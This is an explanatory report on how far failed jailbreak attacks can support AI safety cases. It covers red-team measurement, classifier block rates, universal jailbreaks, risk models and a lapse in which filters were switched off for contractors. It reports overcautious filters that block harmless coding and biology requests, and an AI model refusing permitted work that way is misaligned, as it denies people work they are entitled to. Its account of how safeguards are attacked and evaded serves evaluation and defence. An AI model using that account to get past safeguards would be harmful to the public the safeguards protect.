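| Criterion | What it measures | Anthropic's description | Officials' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, so the result is CJS-0 | Very high |
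| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Not scored | High |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Not scored | Unclear |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Not scored | Low while secret, high once public |

The two sides would therefore have reached opposite ends of the scale, because they disagreed about the first criterion. Agreeing on a scale does not establish what a jailbreak can do, but it would have made clear that the whole dispute depended on capability gain and that the useful next step was to test the technique on harder targets. Even that would have required the two sides to exchange evidence in writing.

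Capability gain also changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, the jailbreak would have scored highly. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. A rating is therefore reliable only for the date it was made. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new this year could give them a lot next year if the same technique works on a more capable model.

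Moussouris argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, but the draft lists the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise a jailbreak's level. Under the draft, an expert who agreed with her could rate the finding as more severe for that reason.

Who does the scoring also matters, because a developer has a reason to find no capability gain and an official who has already restricted a model has a reason to find a large one. An independent laboratory that both had accepted beforehand could have run the comparison in days.

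### The new filter and the findings since

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the behavior in Amazon's report, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

That figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic built the classifier to stop. The classifier would probably have reached 99% whether it had fixed the underlying weakness or only learned to recognize one form of attack. If so, the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1. A test with new attacks, run by people who had not seen the classifier's training data, would distinguish them better.

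Even against the same technique, blocking 99% of attempts may not be enough, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic replies that the few cases that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, as Moussouris had predicted. After the model returned, she criticized "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders. Her stronger prediction, that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, looks partly wrong if the 99% figure is right, though she could answer that a fix that hampers defenders is not meaningful.

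Better evidence for the safeguards as a whole came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department had imposed the controls, so the center had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But the only public account is Anthropic's summary, which omits the number of attacks and the time the testers spent.

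In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 but withheld it. There are good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak, and Pliny's record makes the claim more credible than a stranger's. Suppose Pliny would make such a claim 80% of the time with a universal technique and 20% of the time with a narrower one. The claim then favors a universal jailbreak by four to one. A reader who thinks the June claim was exaggerated might raise the second figure to 40%, which cuts the ratio to two to one. An independent tester could settle whether the jailbreak is universal, without publishing it, by choosing new questions and watching Pliny use the technique on them.

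The public tests since the launch mostly show that Fable 5 is hard to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak among its 1,500 static jailbreaks. Franco's adaptive search succeeded on 5% of requests. 0DIN's 11 unpublished jailbreaks may include serious ones, but outsiders can't tell. None of these results contradicts Anthropic's claim about universal jailbreaks, but they do show that some attacks get past the filters.

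Less is known about biology, where a failure could do the most harm. FAR.AI's random search is little help here because it found no universal biology jailbreak even in the much weaker Grok 4.5. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests on to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Anthropic called this overly broad and said it hoped to narrow the filters soon, and it has since announced improvements to the biology safeguards. If the newer filters let more requests through, attacks that the launch version survived are weaker evidence about them. Similarly, the bounty on a prototype that refused 44% of traffic was a poor guide to the filter that the public later broke.

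## Survived attacks as evidence in AI safety cases

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge how likely harm is, and a record of failed attacks provides only part of the evidence for that judgment. A safety case starts with one top claim, such as "this assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm". The developer breaks this claim into narrower ones until each of the narrowest can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test result or an expert's judgment.

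*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds of safety case that address misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful thing. In a control case, the argument is that the model could do it, but safeguards stop people from using that ability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) adds a third kind, based on trustworthiness, in which the model could do harm but can be trusted not to. Failed attacks matter most in a control case, because an attacker who gets past the filter on a model with no dangerous ability gains little.

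*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, is a control case for an imaginary developer. The attackers are novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. In outline, the case runs as follows:

- **Top claim:** The assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold.
  1. The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one known route.
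  2. While the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
  3. The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

Red-teamers' failure to break the safeguards supports claim 2 only if the requests, safeguards, red-teamers and model in the test were suitable stand-ins for the real ones. The case includes a separate subclaim for each.

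### From hours of attack to a level of risk

Clymer and colleagues don't assume that the safeguards will hold. They measure how much time it takes to get around them:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the route.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order. The developer plots the number of answers each person obtains against the hours spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team estimates by trying to open new accounts.
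4. The developer combines the curves into E(r), the time a novice would spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.
5. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they are willing to work, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time.

The expected harm per year is then:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) describes how long novices keep working, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. Safeguards enter only through p(t), by delaying the novice. If a novice can use Q answers a day, then:

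$$p_{\text{safeguarded}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The assistant's contribution is the risk with it minus the risk if nobody had released it.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten novices start each year. They last 60 days on average before giving up, and are equally likely to give up on any day. The work takes 200 days without AI, or 50 days and 100 requests with an unprotected assistant. Of those who finish, 1% succeed.

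| Situation | Days needed | Novices who last that long | Expected successes per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 50 | 43% | 4.3 |
| Safeguards cost one day per request | 150 | 8.2% | 0.82 |
| Safeguards cost two days in total | 52 | 42% | 4.2 |

Safeguards that take an attacker a day per request to defeat remove about 88% of the risk that the assistant adds. If a novice can defeat the safeguards once, in two days, with a universal jailbreak, they remove only about 4%.

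A single failed attack doesn't show whether an attacker would have to start over for each request or could find a universal jailbreak that works for all of them. If a red-teamer works for 40 hours without success, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the developer can be 95% confident only that a first success takes more than about 13 hours on average. At that rate, 100 requests would take more than about 1,300 hours if each took as long as the first, but the other 99 would take almost no time if the first success were a universal jailbreak. A red team that gets a few answers can be more useful for estimating the total time than one that gets none, because the developer can see whether the second answer came more easily than the first.

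### The assumptions that carry the result

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind the risk model and acknowledge that some are false, but they argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. One is that attempts are independent and their number is fixed. A jailbreak posted online would violate this assumption, because it would help many novices at once and might tempt new ones to try. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

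The result also depends heavily on how long novices are willing to work. If they keep working for 120 days on average instead of 60, the risk that the assistant adds with one-day-per-request safeguards roughly doubles, from 0.46 to 0.98 successes per century. The estimate of how long novices keep working comes from expert opinion, and red-teaming cannot improve it.

The red team has to be at least as dangerous as the novices. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards and give them money and access to black markets for jailbreaks. The contractors would earn bonuses for success and hold no shares in the developer. The developer would drop those who did much worse than the rest. Without such conditions, an attack could fail simply because the attacker was bored or preferred not to delay a release.

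Finally, the case depends on the developer reacting in time. Clymer and colleagues allow one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. That was short enough in an example simulation, where the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared, because novices still needed time to finish their work. A month would be far too long for a harm that takes a few days and a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues don't solve that problem.

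Anthropic made a similar assumption in its February 2026 Risk Report. It expected non-experts to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, and it was less confident in its safeguards if a short session were enough.

### Repairing a weak argument

Many announcements of survived attacks amount to this:

1. A professional red team attacked our filter for 40 hours and did not break it.
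2. Therefore the filter stops people from getting help with biological weapons.
3. Therefore the assistant is safe to release.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that the developer first state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming. The developer then lists the safeguards, including those that keep the others working over time, and documents the evidence, which outsiders gather or check. Finally, the developer plans regular reassessments and decides whether all of this is sufficient. The institute also recommends showing the justification for that decision to outsiders who can criticize it.

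The next table repairs the weak argument with invented details.

| Missing fact | What the developer adds |
|---|---|
| Skill | Three contractors, each of whom had broken last year's filter |
| Access | A customer's access, plus a description of how the filter works |
| Effort | 40 hours each |
| How the developer judged success | Outside biologists wrote 30 questions, and graders caught 48 of 50 harmful answers planted among the results |
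| What else anyone tried | One automated search, which got answers to 2 of the 30 questions |
| Changes since the test | None to the filter or the model |

The developer can now defend the narrower conclusion that people like these contractors need more than 40 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak in this version. This was a severe test of that claim, because if the average were 40 hours or less, 120 hours of work would have found one at least 95% of the time. If all three contractors tried the same ideas, their work counts as only about 40 hours of testing, and the developer can only claim that the average is more than about 13 hours.

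The repair also shows that the automated search got two answers, which counts against the safeguard. Step 3 still doesn't follow, because the developer would first have to use the attack times in a risk estimate and support the rest of the safety case.

Real developer documents fall between the two versions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, describes it as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". The overview cites offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as evidence. The claim is sensibly modest because it compares two models and doesn't imply that the new one is unbreakable. But the overview doesn't give the hours of testing, the number of attackers or the number of successful attacks, and refers readers to a longer system card.

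OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that Astra did not refuse was about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is good evidence of improvement against attacks like those in the set.

OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Such regression tests show whether previously fixed weaknesses remain fixed, but the company's new rounds of automated red-teaming, which used its latest attacking models, were more likely to expose an unknown weakness.

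### What a patch or a new model does to old evidence

An attack tests the system as it was at the time. Suppose the doubter from the earlier examples is 34.5% confident in a filter after it survived a strong attack. The developer then retrains the filter, and the doubter thinks there is a 30% chance that retraining effectively made it a new filter, with the usual 5% chance of being robust. The doubter's confidence should fall to 0.7 × 34.5% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 26%. If the developer replaces the filter entirely, the doubter's confidence should return to 5%, unless the developer's record justifies starting higher.

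If each of ten small updates to a safeguard has a 5% chance of opening a serious hole, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. Anthropic wrote in February that it had repeatedly altered its filters to make them more robust and to reduce costs. It generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying significant changes. That is good practice, but its value depends on who decides which changes are significant.

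A new model can weaken old evidence even when the filter stays the same. In the invented example, if a more capable assistant cut the novice's work from 50 days to 20 while evading the safeguards still took 100 days, the added risk would more than double, from 0.46 to about 1.0 successes per century. The red team's results would be the same.

A successful attack on an earlier system is also somewhat weaker evidence about its successor. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the AI Security Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. That result belongs in the base rate for OpenAI's models, though it doesn't prove that GPT-6 Astra has a universal jailbreak. A developer who sets aside an old break because the system has changed should, for the same reason, discount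 attacks that the earlier system survived.

A developer can preserve more of the evidence by making its claim about the maintained system instead of a single version. Clymer and colleagues treat patching as a safeguard. Their hypothetical developer adds new jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. In the test, it also updates them whenever a red-teamer has obtained three answers. Otherwise a red-teamer with a new jailbreak could get through the whole list in a day, whereas a real novice could use only a few answers in that time. If several successive versions hold up under this kind of testing, that is evidence that the developer's process works, even though the early versions no longer exist.

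### Adding a different line of argument

Engineers often support an important claim with two separate arguments, or "legs", in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out how much the second leg adds. They considered the claim that a safety program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. One leg was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a formal check that the software met its specification.

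In one plausible example, a formal check and testing each left a 12% doubt about the claim when used alone. Together they left 4.5%, compared with the 1.4% that multiplying the doubts would give if they were independent. The doubts were not independent because a wrong specification could cause errors in both the formal check and the oracle, the person or program that decides whether each test passed.

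Passing two tests is weaker evidence that a safeguard works if both tests could share a flaw. Suppose a weak filter has a 10% chance of surviving a red team and a 10% chance of passing a separate audit. If these chances are independent, it passes both 1% of the time, and passing both raises a doubter's confidence that the filter works from 5% to 84%. But if there is a 5% chance that both tests use a faulty grader that passes everything, the weak filter passes both about 5.3% of the time, and the doubter's confidence rises to only 50%.

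More surprisingly, Littlewood and Wright found cases in which a second leg that was favorable on its own made the overall argument weaker:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful formal check only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The expert in this example thought that software built to a correct specification had only about a 1% chance of being flawless. If the specification was correct, the formal check would almost certainly reject flawed software. If the specification was wrong, the check would always succeed under the model's assumptions. A success therefore raised the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%, and software built to a wrong specification was more likely to be unsafe.

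In another case, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered the expert's confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because the expert began to suspect that the test oracle was missing failures. Littlewood and Wright noted that some of the beliefs behind the table seemed unrealistic and took no position on whether real experts would hold similar ones. The examples are a reason to check what two legs of an argument have in common, but not to leave out the second leg.

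The best second line of evidence for a safeguard is one that a faulty red-team test would not affect. Anthropic, for example, pays outside companies to search the dark web for universal jailbreaks and for markets that sell them. Finding none is weak evidence by itself, since criminals hide jailbreaks that work, but it doesn't depend on the same questions, graders or participants as the red-team bounty.

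### Doubts that would defeat the case

Even strong evidence from attacks can raise confidence in a safety case only to a limited extent if the case has many other parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studied a fragment of the 2024 template. The fragment concerned whether a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It had seven components, all of which had to hold, so 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each.

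They combined the components in two ways. The first multiplies the confidence in each component, which assumes that the components are independent. The second subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%, which gives a lower bound however the doubts are related. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 80% and 90% in the main pieces of evidence, the first method gave an overall confidence of about 20% and the second gave zero.

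Better red-teaming can add little confidence when the rest of a safety case is shaky. If confidence in each of the seven components is 90%, multiplying them gives 48% for the whole case. Making the red-team component completely certain raises that only to 53%. Barrett and colleagues also point out that this method penalizes openness, because a developer who states an assumption gets a lower score than one who leaves it out. The numbers are therefore better for finding the weakest parts of one case than for comparing two cases.

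The method Barrett and colleagues used also requires developers to list "defeaters", doubts that would overturn a claim if correct. While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it targets and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. The developer can resolve a defeater by refuting it, changing the system or the argument, or explicitly accepting a minor remaining risk.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend recruiting outsiders whose job is to find flaws. They cite a missile defense system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. For the repaired argument about the filter, a critic might list these defeaters:

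- The 30 questions leave out a topic that matters.
- The graders miss one particular kind of harmful answer.
- Somebody publishes a working jailbreak.
- Some people can reach the model without going through the filter.

The last of these happened at Anthropic, where a setting meant only for internal use turned off blocking and logging for outside contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this access, and many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out even fairly basic threats. The gap lasted eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological threats, though to no higher than "low".

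No bounty could have revealed this gap, because bounty hunters attack the filter and these conversations never reached it. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the evidence for claim 2 could have been perfect even though the developer was not keeping the safeguards in place, as claim 3 requires.

### A cost to the attacker or a probability of harm

Developers could use failed attacks to support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, such as "a skilled contractor needs more than 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak". Red-teamers can measure that effort directly, and a critic can refute the claim by reliably finding a universal jailbreak in less time. Effort can also be compared between models. The AI Security Institute, for example, found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models.

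Knowing how much effort an attack takes isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because some attackers can put in far more effort than others. Once one person publishes the technique, everyone else may need almost no effort to use it. Anthropic's stated goal that its stronger safeguards be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse is a claim about effort, but it doesn't specify how persistent the attempts are.

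A probability of harm is closer to what a government or a board of directors needs. They can weigh it against the AI model's benefits and use it to compare a better filter with other ways of reducing harm, such as strengthening the systems that attackers target. However, most of the inputs are guesses. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that too much caution would produce false alarms. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

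Barrett and colleagues add that developers can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. Few people could be confident that a model poses no cyber risk. Developers can more easily defend a claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most a stated percentage.

Developers can report both the cost and the probability. The cost is better to publish as a test result because others can check it. The probability belongs one level higher in the safety case, with every expert estimate shown, so that a reader who thinks novices will work for 120 days instead of 60 can change that figure and see the effect on the probability.

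### Whether failed attacks can carry the main weight

Failed attacks can provide much of the evidence in a safety case when the harm requires long, repeated help, the likely attackers are weaker than the red team, and the developer can fix a vulnerability before anyone finishes exploiting it. Clymer and colleagues chose these conditions. Under them, the case can still hold if someone discovers a universal jailbreak, so the developer doesn't have to show that none exists.

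The first argument for giving failed attacks a smaller role is that it is hard to know when those conditions hold, as the dispute over Fable 5 illustrates. Failed attacks are also more useful to someone who already has grounds for confidence, as in conservative Bayesian inference, but those grounds must come from a source other than the attacks.

Attackers may also become stronger than the testers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says that it may eventually need to stop people more sophisticated than its current red-teaming can simulate. If its current testers then failed to break a safeguard, that would be weak evidence that the safeguard works, however many hours they spent. A developer could offer the most dangerous abilities only to vetted customers, but it would need evidence that the vetting works.
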